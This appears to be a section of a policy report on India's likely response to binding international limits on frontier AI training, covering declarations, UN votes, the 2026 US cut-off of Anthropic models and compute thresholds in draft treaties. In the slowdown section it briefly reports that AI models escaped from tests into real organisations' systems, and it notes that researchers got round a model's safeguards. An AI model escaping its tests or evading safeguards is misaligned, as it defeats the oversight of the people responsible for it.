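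None of this limits the training of models. If anything, the declaration is meant to help its signatories build more AI, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links it to competition with China. Pax Silica could still affect whether India accepts a future treaty. A country that depends on American chips and has joined an American supply group has more to lose by refusing an agreement that Washington sponsors. But membership also gives India a way to get chips without accepting any limit, which makes chips a weaker incentive to sign a treaty.

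In July 2026 China established a different forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, to make international dialogue on AI governance permanent. It had 29 participating countries, including many members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India and China, but India did not join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain this, and warns that staying out could leave India isolated when others write the rules.

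Those reasons are a commentator's guess, though a plausible one. India and China have a disputed border, and China led the opposition to India's membership of the NSG. India might have declined to join any standing body headquartered in Shanghai, whatever its plans for AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could face a similar problem, because the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council.

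India still works with China on AI in forums where it has equal standing. At the BRICS summit it hosted in New Delhi in September 2026, leaders issued a declaration calling for AI access, safety, security and cooperation, especially for the Global South. President Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), an opinion article in The Pioneer, observes that the leaders recognised AI's risks but put no restraint on frontier development.

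### Capacity first, and the UN as the venue

The Indian government gave its fullest recent explanation of its position in Geneva on 7 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the General Assembly created for all countries. According to Guterres, as reported by allAfrica, 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before.

Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, endorsed human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). But he said countries in the Global South "must first close the glaring capacity gaps" if they are to take a meaningful part in AI governance. He also said the dialogue had to take place at the UN, and urged governments to choose "consensus over conflict".

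The most informative word in the speech is "first". Read strictly, it means that help with computing power, skills and institutions must come before rules. India took a similar stance on the Montreal Protocol in 1990, but that time its delegation helped draft specific terms. Singh did not name a sum, a technology or an obligation that India would accept in return, so his speech is closer to an opening position, and it may have been mainly a request for aid.

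His preference for the UN also has a practical side. India has no veto in the Security Council, but any country can block a text in a forum that decides by consensus, as India did with the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996. Singh may not have had this in mind, but an AI treaty negotiated by consensus would give India more control over the wording than one that a few leading states finished and then opened for signature.

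On 22 September 2026 Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar repeated the concern about inequality, warning that the changes AI brings must not create new divides. He asked developing countries to use their existing platforms to "highlight the concerns of the Global South", according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026). He also wanted AI governance to remain "human-centric". Neither minister proposed or ruled out a limit on frontier models.

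### Votes on military AI

India has been more willing to dissent when the subject is weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against it. India wanted to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which it belongs and whose members decide by consensus. Indian diplomats have also called a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature.

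Two years later, on 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. It urges states to keep human oversight central to any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to publish national policies that reflect this. India abstained, according to *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026). The abstention rests on this commentary by Ballawar, who once worked with the foreign ministry's policy planning division, and it does not include the roll call.

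India seems to agree with the resolution's main principle. On 24 February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". According to Ballawar, India abstained because it worried that the resolution did not reflect the security of all states, particularly nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and might lead to unequal obligations. He adds that India fears too much attention to AI's risks could stigmatise technologies that developing countries need.

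If that explanation is right, India was so cautious that it abstained on a non-binding version of something its government had already decided to do. The abstention fits India's record on treaties, since few security programmes matter more to a state than nuclear command. But it is weak evidence of how India would treat a cap on civilian AI training, unless its armed forces came to depend on large models trained in India.

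India did co-sponsor the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026. In October it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it had developed a domestic framework for judging whether AI in defence is trustworthy. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) lists reliability, safety and transparency among the framework's principles. On military AI too, India prefers to take part in international discussions while writing and applying its own rules.

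### Three calls on frontier AI in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 governments began to address frontier models more directly. The leaders of Norway and Finland published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

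India is not among the signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, so the list is not purely Western. South Africa and the Emirates are BRICS members, so membership did not prevent a country from signing.

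India's absence from the list of signatories is not good evidence that it considered and rejected verification or capability thresholds. None of the nine nuclear-armed states signed, and neither did Japan or Brazil. The call also remained open for endorsement, so India could have added its name after 21 September.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and welcomed the earlier Call for Control as groundwork, according to the text published by Macron's office (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the first six countries to sign as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. India was not among them, despite its partnership with France on AI.

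It is unclear whether India has joined since 9 November. Macron said in a message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 leaders had signed by then, but the UN's report of the message does not name them, and no published list could be found. It is also unclear whether India endorsed the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which came out of that summit. Neither the UN's report nor Xinhua's lists the endorsing governments, and no list could be found elsewhere.

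An Indian signature on the Bridgetown Call would reveal little, because its main request is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, which India had been asking for since at least July. A signature on the Call for Control would reveal more, because that text raises the subjects of verification and thresholds, which a binding limit would need.

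### The slowdown debate in India

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American laboratories began asking for a slowdown themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and entered real organisations' systems.

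The Indian government did not take up the idea when it hosted the BRICS summit. Jaishankar's remarks on 22 September are the closest thing to an official reply. He spoke about new divides and inclusion, not the pace of development, and neither supported nor opposed the idea. A government that sees AI mainly as a question of access has little reason to comment on how fast American companies should develop it.

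MK thought this a missed opportunity. He wanted India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement to pace development, and described what it should contain:

- Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies, with access to training systems, safety practices and incident reports.
- Governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a temporary halt.
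- The agreement would have outside inspection and a fixed date for review.
- Countries outside the frontier would get wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages.

The last item addresses an objection MK raises himself, that a pause could let American and Chinese companies preserve their lead. The review date would help with an older Indian grievance, that the NPT was made permanent. MK therefore designed his pause with Indian objections in mind, but he offers no evidence that anyone in government supports it.

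CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts think India is not yet pushing the frontier, so spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences is a more immediate concern. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) quotes industry experts on the voluntary accord that American companies signed with President Trump. The experts wanted an Indian framework suited to the country's languages, its scale and its many businesses that build applications on existing models. They were concerned about deepfakes and cyberattacks, and disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

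The two camps are closer than they look. Indian companies could keep building on today's models during a pause in training more powerful ones. The pause would hurt adoption if the next generation were going to be much cheaper or much better in Indian languages, because India would wait longer for something it needs. The camps disagree partly about how large those improvements will be and partly about diplomatic effort, since a government that uses its influence to limit the pace of foreign laboratories has less left for securing chips and access.

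A third position is that India should lead on safety without necessarily asking for a pause. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article from the week before the Call for Control, urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that helped India and set an example for other emerging economies. This fits the official line better than a slowdown does, because India would be offering a model for others rather than accepting a restriction. These views all come from commentators, analysts and people in industry, and do not show what Indian voters think.

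### How much a voluntary signature reveals

India has readily signed texts about access, development, trust and supply chains, most reliably when it was host or co-chair or when the group offered something it wanted. It has been slower to sign texts on military AI, and it has not joined a body led by China. It has signed only one text that mentions dangerous thresholds, in 2024, and the declaration from the summit it hosted two years later left that subject out.

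These signatures are weak evidence that India would accept a treaty, because governments that would reject binding limits can sign the same declaration. Suppose 95% of willing governments would sign, and 90% of unwilling ones. If the initial estimate that India is willing were 50%, its signature should raise that estimate only to about 51%. A refusal would be stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 33%. These percentages are invented, but the United States, China and Russia all signed the New Delhi Declaration, so the true difference in signing rates is probably small.

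Refusals can mislead too, when a country objects to the sponsor or venue rather than the content. India's decision on the Shanghai organisation is probably an example. Its vote against the autonomous weapons resolution is stronger evidence, because the resolution committed countries to very little and nearly every other country supported it.

India's nuclear history shows that its voluntary positions can be a poor guide to what it will accept in law. India backed the talks on a nuclear test ban and then voted against the treaty, and it still refuses to make its voluntary moratorium on tests legally binding. For India, a voluntary pledge can replace a treaty instead of leading to one. India might sincerely promise to test frontier models, or even to refrain from training them, and still oppose a binding version of that promise.

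Nothing in this record shows that anyone has formally asked India to accept a binding limit on frontier AI. The framework that Guterres proposed in November could lead to the first such request, but he has not said it should be binding. The closest test so far is autonomous weapons, on which many governments want a treaty. India has said that it is too early for one, and that the talks should stay in a forum where it can withhold consent.

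## How India responded when American models were cut off in 2026

India could sign or ignore most AI declarations with few consequences, but the June 2026 cut-off denied Indian companies and ministries models they used or wanted. India's requests over the following weeks show what the country, under pressure, seeks from the leading AI power. They are weaker evidence of what it would give in return, because India was asking for access to models and nobody was offering it a treaty.

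### The restricted launch and the June order

The American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, which attackers could exploit while defenders were still trying to repair them. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026).

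One of the Indian government's first concerns was the banks. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the challenge "unprecedented" and asked the banks' association to prepare a joint response, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their software for flaws that Mythos might find. Infosys makes Finacle, a widely used banking system.

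The government also wanted the model itself. By May it was discussing Project Glasswing with the United States and had reportedly asked Anthropic to host its models in India. Officials worried about national security, data protection and legal jurisdiction, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026). One person involved said that government and finance could use advanced models safely only if the models ran inside India or on a government-approved cloud service.

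On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing. Fewer than ten were Indian, some public and some private, and nobody disclosed their names. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* lists 13 other countries in the same expansion, most of them American allies. India was included even though it is not a US treaty ally.

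A week later Anthropic released two newer models. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Indian organisations that had just received Mythos Preview therefore probably kept access to it.

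The US government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, which it treated as a national security risk. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The order was not aimed at India, and American allies lost access too. India had not caused the cut-off and could not have prevented it.

Indian users had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. The cutoff had a larger effect on their confidence in American models generally. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* pointed out that banks, telecoms companies and public agencies that built their work around an American model now had to plan for losing it without warning.

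### What Krishnan asked for and what Washington answered

S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington on 25 June during a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. He said India had asked how American AI could become "a reliable source of technology", and that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if India was going to use it, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). His delegation also wanted clarity about US rules.

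Krishnan's request was modest if read literally. He objected to losing access suddenly, and a long notice period might have met that objection. But he didn't publicly specify how long the notice should be, which models it should cover, or what should happen if the United States broke its promise.

Krishnan gave two versions of the American answer. He told ANI that for trusted partners "access will not be an issue". In the version Seth reported, American officials had said that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan called that "an understanding" and added, "I think that was an assurance." The second version is more definite, but it covers only access India already has, so the United States could keep that promise and still refuse India the next model.

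Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more guarded and did not repeat the promise that Krishnan had described. He said the talks were too sensitive to discuss in public and that the United States would take a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely (ANI, *US-India AI Talks*, 2026). The next day the US government called India a potential "comprehensive partner" in Pax Silica (IANS, *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch*, 2026). Neither that phrase nor "trusted partner" has a public definition, so India cannot tell from either one what it can count on.

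No official mentioned a written assurance, and neither government appears to have published one since. Press accounts of the San Francisco Declaration, which both signed in November, mention no promise of continued access to models.

The clearest written terms from June are between the US government and Anthropic. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had done so because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Five days after Krishnan reported an assurance against cut-offs, the US government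 had therefore reserved the right to impose another cut-off, and India could lose access because an American company had failed to satisfy that government.

### India's access since July

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. The US government had approved it for some American organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reported that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. That conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which the formal controls had ended, though the difference mattered little to any Indian agency still waiting for the model.

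On 13 July Krishnan said access to Mythos and similar systems involved "a formal process that is currently being negotiated", according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). It is unclear why access was still being negotiated, because some Indian government bodies had reportedly received Mythos Preview in June. The national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, may not have been one of them, or the government may have been asking for the newer Mythos 5.

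CERT-In eventually got access to Mythos, about six months after India's talks in May. On 3 November IT ministry sources said the agency would start using it slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The sources did not say which version the agency got, and neither side has published the terms.

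### Substitute models and plans for domestic infrastructure

While it waited, CERT-In set up an isolated test facility that officials called a "war room". Staff there used other AI models to find and repair flaws in important software. Krishnan described the work as a "dry run" for the arrival of Mythos, so the facility was partly preparation for using the American model as well as a replacement for it.

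Krishnan said the substitutes were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos", according to Gupta. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), which seems to describe the same speech, instead reports that existing models could carry out 60–70% of the testing. These claims differ because a model might complete most of the routine tests and still miss nearly all the flaws whose discovery makes Mythos dangerous. Krishnan probably meant capability, since Gupta quotes him directly and IANS repeated that version ten days later. Neither report explains how anyone arrived at the figure.

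The government did not name the substitutes either, which makes it hard to judge how independent the facility is. If they were American models that CERT-In used over the internet, another US order could cut off access to them too. Open-weight models are safer because users can download them and run them on their own machines, where no American order can switch them off. Gupta found that Indian companies were considering two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen. But Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, warned that the United States might read widespread use of Chinese models as "a geopolitical signal".

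The government also began planning for more infrastructure under Indian control. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that by 15 June, three days after the order, the government had asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The recommendations might lead the government to expand the IndiaAI Mission, launched in 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion), or to start a new programme. The next phase would include more data centres inside India. Kumar was relaying an Economic Times report that cited one source and described a review rather than new funding.

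The order gave supporters of this kind of independence a much better argument, but India was already pursuing it before June. The IndiaAI Mission was two years old, and the request for local hosting came a month before the cut-off.

### The Trusted AI Corridor

The most developed Indian proposal for securing access also predates the cut-off. On 18 May Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, called for a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States. In *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026), he expected American allies such as Japan and Britain to get the best models first, partly because they already had procedures for receiving controlled technology, while India would need new ones.

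Under Chaudhuri's proposal, the two governments would agree on protocols that made it easier, and clearly legal, for American companies to share their most advanced models with Indian users, businesses and officials. India would give assurances about how it used the models and adjust its regulations where necessary. Chaudhuri leaves the content of those assurances to negotiators. He says the main American worry would be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, and he names China and Russia as the likely culprits. India would therefore probably have to show that the technology would not leak, and it made a similar promise about sensitive nuclear technology in 2005. Chaudhuri does not suggest that India should limit the models it trains.

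He says India needed determined supporters in Washington to obtain jet engines and drones, and that "a strategic push from the White House" finally succeeded. He cites the nuclear negotiations of 2005–2008 as another example of how hard it is to get protected technology to India, but he does not propose copying the terms of the nuclear deal.

Chaudhuri also warns American companies not to take the Indian market for granted. He expects that if Indians could not use the best models, the Indian government would make market access harder and look for alternatives. "Regulation, as any government well knows, can be used as leverage," he writes. This is one analyst's prediction, published before the cut-off, and Krishnan made no such threat in his reported remarks.

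After the cut-off, others sought a better or clearer status for India. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should seek "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Bindra wanted published tiers of eligibility so that access would not become a bargaining tool. Allied status would not have helped in June, because the order covered every foreign national, but it might have shortened India's wait for Mythos afterwards.

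### How the request compares with the fuel assurances

In June 2026, India worried that a foreign government could cut off AI models that Indian systems had come to rely on, just as it had worried about its supply of nuclear fuel. India addressed the fuel worry in the 2008 nuclear deal with several layers of protection, few of which have a counterpart in the talks on AI.

| Protection in the nuclear deal | Counterpart for AI in 2026 |
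|---|---|
| Written US commitment to uninterrupted fuel supply | A spoken assurance, as India reported it |
| Help to buy from firms in several nations | None promised |
| A fuel reserve for the lifetime of the reactors | None promised |
| A group of friendly suppliers to restore supply | None promised |
| A right to take "corrective measures" | No agreed right, but India prepared substitutes |
| A year's notice to end the agreement, with some exceptions | None; the June order took effect at once |

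The promise of continuity recurs, as does a flattering description of India that has no fixed legal meaning. India was called a "responsible state" in 2005 and a trusted partner in 2026. The 2005 phrase led to changes in law and export rules, but only after three years and a great deal of American effort.

Alternative suppliers are harder to find for AI than for uranium. Several countries sell India uranium, but Chaudhuri writes that all the companies able to build frontier models are American, and he puts comparable Chinese models seven to eighteen months behind. Signing up with a second American company would protect India against a bankruptcy or a commercial dispute, but not against a US order. In June OpenAI also limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request. Chaudhuri thinks letting Chinese proprietary models test sensitive Indian systems would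 be close to reckless, given the disputed border, but he notes that some technical experts consider open-source Chinese models safe if engineers adapt them properly.

The lack of a reserve matters more for AI. A reactor can run for months on the fuel already inside it, whereas a model on a foreign server stops as soon as its owner disables it. Hosting the model in India would not create a reserve if Anthropic still controlled it. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to cut off Indian users of a server in Mumbai too. India would need its own copy of the model, which an American company would be very reluctant to hand over. Downloaded open-weight models are the closest thing to a stockpile that India can get now, but unlike uranium, they lose much of their value as newer models appear.

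The fuel assurances, as the State Department read them, covered only disruptions that India had not caused. An assurance on the same terms would have covered the June order. But the United States stopped access because it thought the model might be unsafe. Any serious treaty on frontier AI would probably give some authority the power to do the same, and such a treaty could not also promise that access would never stop.

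Checking models before release would reduce this conflict, because no Indian bank would yet rely on a model that reviewers stopped. Krishnan told Seth that American officials were considering an internal review of models before companies released them. A licensing system could give India some of the predictability it asked for, if withdrawals after release were rare and came with notice or a substitute.

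### Readier to bargain, or readier to build?

The cut-off may have made India more willing to accept restraint in return for guaranteed access. Indian officials kept asking for Mythos after the order had shown how easily they could lose it. In July Krishnan called access a key priority, and CERT-In accepted it when it was offered. The government had not given up on American models, since it spent the summer negotiating for one. The cut-off also showed India that access without a guarantee was worth less than it had seemed, which should make a firm guarantee more valuable.

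The cut-off may instead have convinced India that it could not rely on any foreign promise. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the youth wing of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, said the day after the order that there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Government sources told ANI that they were supporting Indian models to achieve strategic autonomy. If India means to build its own frontier models, a cap on training becomes harder to accept, because it would restrict the models India wants to have in case it is cut off again.

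India's actions support both readings. In the speech Gupta quotes, Krishnan said India was seeking access to Mythos and "cannot wait for that process". Building a domestic fallback does not show that India has ruled out a bargain, because a better fallback would also strengthen its position in any negotiation. With nuclear power, India built its own reactors and later accepted inspections in exchange for imported fuel.

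There is better evidence that India would accept a bargain limiting how it uses foreign models than one limiting what it builds. India might well promise to keep American models secure and prevent others from copying them, since it would give up little by doing so and has made similar promises before. Nothing it said or did after June suggests that it would stop training its own models in return for access, and the talk of strategic autonomy suggests it would not. But nobody asked it to, so this is an inference from India's priorities.

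India's success in getting Mythos also makes access a weaker incentive to join a treaty. CERT-In received the model in November without India publicly accepting any limit on AI development. A treaty that offered only access would give India little beyond what it could hope to get by negotiating with Washington. Written terms, a notice period and a supply that did not depend on one government would be more valuable to India, because it asked for reliability in June and got only a spoken assurance.

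## Which proposed limits would bind India

India plans to build its own models, and how much a cap on training would restrict those plans depends on where the cap is set. Indian developers have enough chips to exceed the lowest proposed caps within days, but far too few to reach the highest.

### India's chips and their owners

India's best-documented computing power is a pool of GPUs that the government subsidises for startups, researchers and public bodies under the IndiaAI Mission. The pool had 38,231 GPUs in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). A trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the total at 62,000 and the government's goal at 200,000, but no official count seems to confirm the increase. In October the government planned to add another 10,000 through a new round of bidding.

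Private companies own most of these chips. They bid to supply computing time, and the government covers part of the price for approved users. In February, PIB, the government's press office, put the subsidised price at 65 rupees (about 70 cents) per GPU per hour. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) names Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services among the 14 suppliers. Large Indian business groups back all three.

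A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, and will buy five years' use of the next 10,000 chips. Under a treaty, India would probably be responsible for the models those foreign customers trained in India.

Private companies may soon own far more chips than the public pool has. Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* reports that Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, about two and a half times the pool's size in March, but the chips are not running yet.

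In a report for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) compare India's 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 with 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China. The comparison is rough because it seems to set India's public pool against national totals. They want India to at least double its GPU count by 2028, which Yotta's project alone would achieve.

### What Indian developers have trained

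The government has approved 20 models for support. Its August reply to parliament, reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), lists those already launched. The largest with a stated size is Sarvam AI's, which has 105 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Others are much smaller, such as ZenteiQ's two Dhir models, which have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, judging by their names.

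There seems to be no published figure for the compute used to train Sarvam's model, but it can be estimated with a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). If Sarvam used 10 trillion tokens and the model used all its parameters on each one, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and if Sarvam's used one-tenth, the total would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of tokens is an assumption, so this estimate shows only that India's largest known training run was probably around 10^24 FLOP.

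An older figure is lower. Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, wrote in *India's AI Gambit* in mid-2025 that a cap of 10^28 FLOP would be 100,000 times what India's language models then used. That implies they used about 10^23 FLOP, though he does not explain how he got the ratio. If both figures are about right, India's largest training run grew roughly tenfold in a year.

An unnamed official claimed in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or explain how their capacity was measured. A model can score close to the leaders on some tests while having used far less compute, so the claim is little evidence of which thresholds India has crossed.

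### How long the public pool would take

A simple formula turns a stock of chips into training times:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An Nvidia H100, the most common chip in the pool's first round, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second. Developers never get all of that, because chips are sometimes idle until data or results from other chips arrive, but 40% is a reasonable assumption. If all 38,000 chips were as fast as an H100, the pool would perform 38,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.5 × 10^19, operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days.

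The table repeats the calculation for a hypothetical cluster of 4,000 chips, which is closer to what one developer might get, and for the reported goal of 200,000 chips.

| Size of training run | 4,000 chips | 38,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 hours | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 days | 18 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 72 days | 7.6 days | 1.4 days |
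| 10^26 FLOP | 2 years | 76 days | 14 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 198 years | 21 years | 4 years |

The figures for 38,000 chips are close to the most the pool could achieve. Its chips vary in type. Of the 18,693 in the first round, 14,376 were Nvidia H100s or the later H200s, but the pool also includes Intel's Gaudi 2, which rents for about a third of the price of AMD's MI300X. The chips are also spread among data centres in six cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. Chips working on one model exchange results constantly, which is much harder between cities than inside one building.

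Official totals may also include chips that are not yet running. In June 2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Many users share the pool. By August 2026 the government had granted 237 projects 9.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run the whole pool for about ten days. Training with lower-precision numbers can roughly double a chip's speed, but that would not make up for splitting the pool between cities and users.

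An Indian developer could realistically pass 10^24 FLOP now and might reach 10^25 with a large allocation. A 10^26 run would need either most of the pool for months or a private cluster like the one Yotta plans. A 10^28 run will be out of reach for years.

### The lowest cap and its inspectors

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would hurt India most. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is about the compute used to train Sarvam's largest model, so Indian developers would have to stop scaling up soon after they had started. They could keep using models they had already trained, but the draft limits further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP, which the whole compute pool could perform in less than two hours.

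The treaty's requirement for approval above 10^22 would affect many more people. A run of that size takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, which cost less than $5,000 at India's subsidised price. Many of the 237 projects with grants probably split their hours among small experiments or run existing models, so they might never need approval. But the average grant is about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough for five training runs of that size.

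To get approval, the developer would have to submit its training code and let the treaty's technical staff examine its data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the data centre, and both would have to agree in writing before training began. The draft gives this power to those two countries by name, so a seat on the treaty's Executive Council would not automatically extend it to India's inspectors.

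The draft would limit approved runs to techniques on an official list, and it counts tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens, among the methods used to build frontier models. In November an Indian company launched Chariot-1, a set of models with a new tokeniser for 12 Indian scripts. The tokeniser needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The company would probably need the technical body's consent to use such a tokeniser in a run above 10^22. The body can grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto them.

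India would also have to declare nearly all its AI hardware. It would have 120 days to move every cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100s into a registered facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. The draft also counts "every supercomputer", which would include the 40 that India's National Supercomputing Mission had deployed by September, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Scientists use these machines for work such as weather forecasting and space research.

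Owners could keep their chips, but India would have to update its register every 90 days and get permission to move chips, even within the country. The draft's rules on chips make no exception for military computers. India would find that hard to accept after a nuclear deal in which it decided for itself which reactors were civilian.

The numerical caps are the same for every country, but the United States and China would each hold a veto over the technical body and over India's medium-sized training runs, while India would have no veto over theirs. The two countries would also keep the larger models they had trained before the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. India would recognise this problem from the 1967 cut-off in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, anyone could keep using the larger models that developers had already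 released for download.

They defend this by arguing that any agreement needs the two leading AI powers and that a small council can act fast if a new danger appears. India would save some money because council members would pay the regular budget. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, so refusing to join would hurt India, which imports the chips in its pool.

### Thresholds that require oversight

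Other designs let large training runs go ahead if a regulator is satisfied. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. He treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and wants it to rise over time, so that it affects only the few largest models. A developer would notify its government before training a model above the threshold. Later it might also have to submit a risk assessment and get permission.

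Almost no Indian developer could cross the training threshold today, so the plan would affect India through its chip imports instead. Belfield's second proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. To import enough chips to expand its pool, India would need a regulator for frontier AI and a system for tracking chips, even if its developers were far below the training threshold. That conflicts with the IT ministry's conclusion, in its 2025 guidelines, that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

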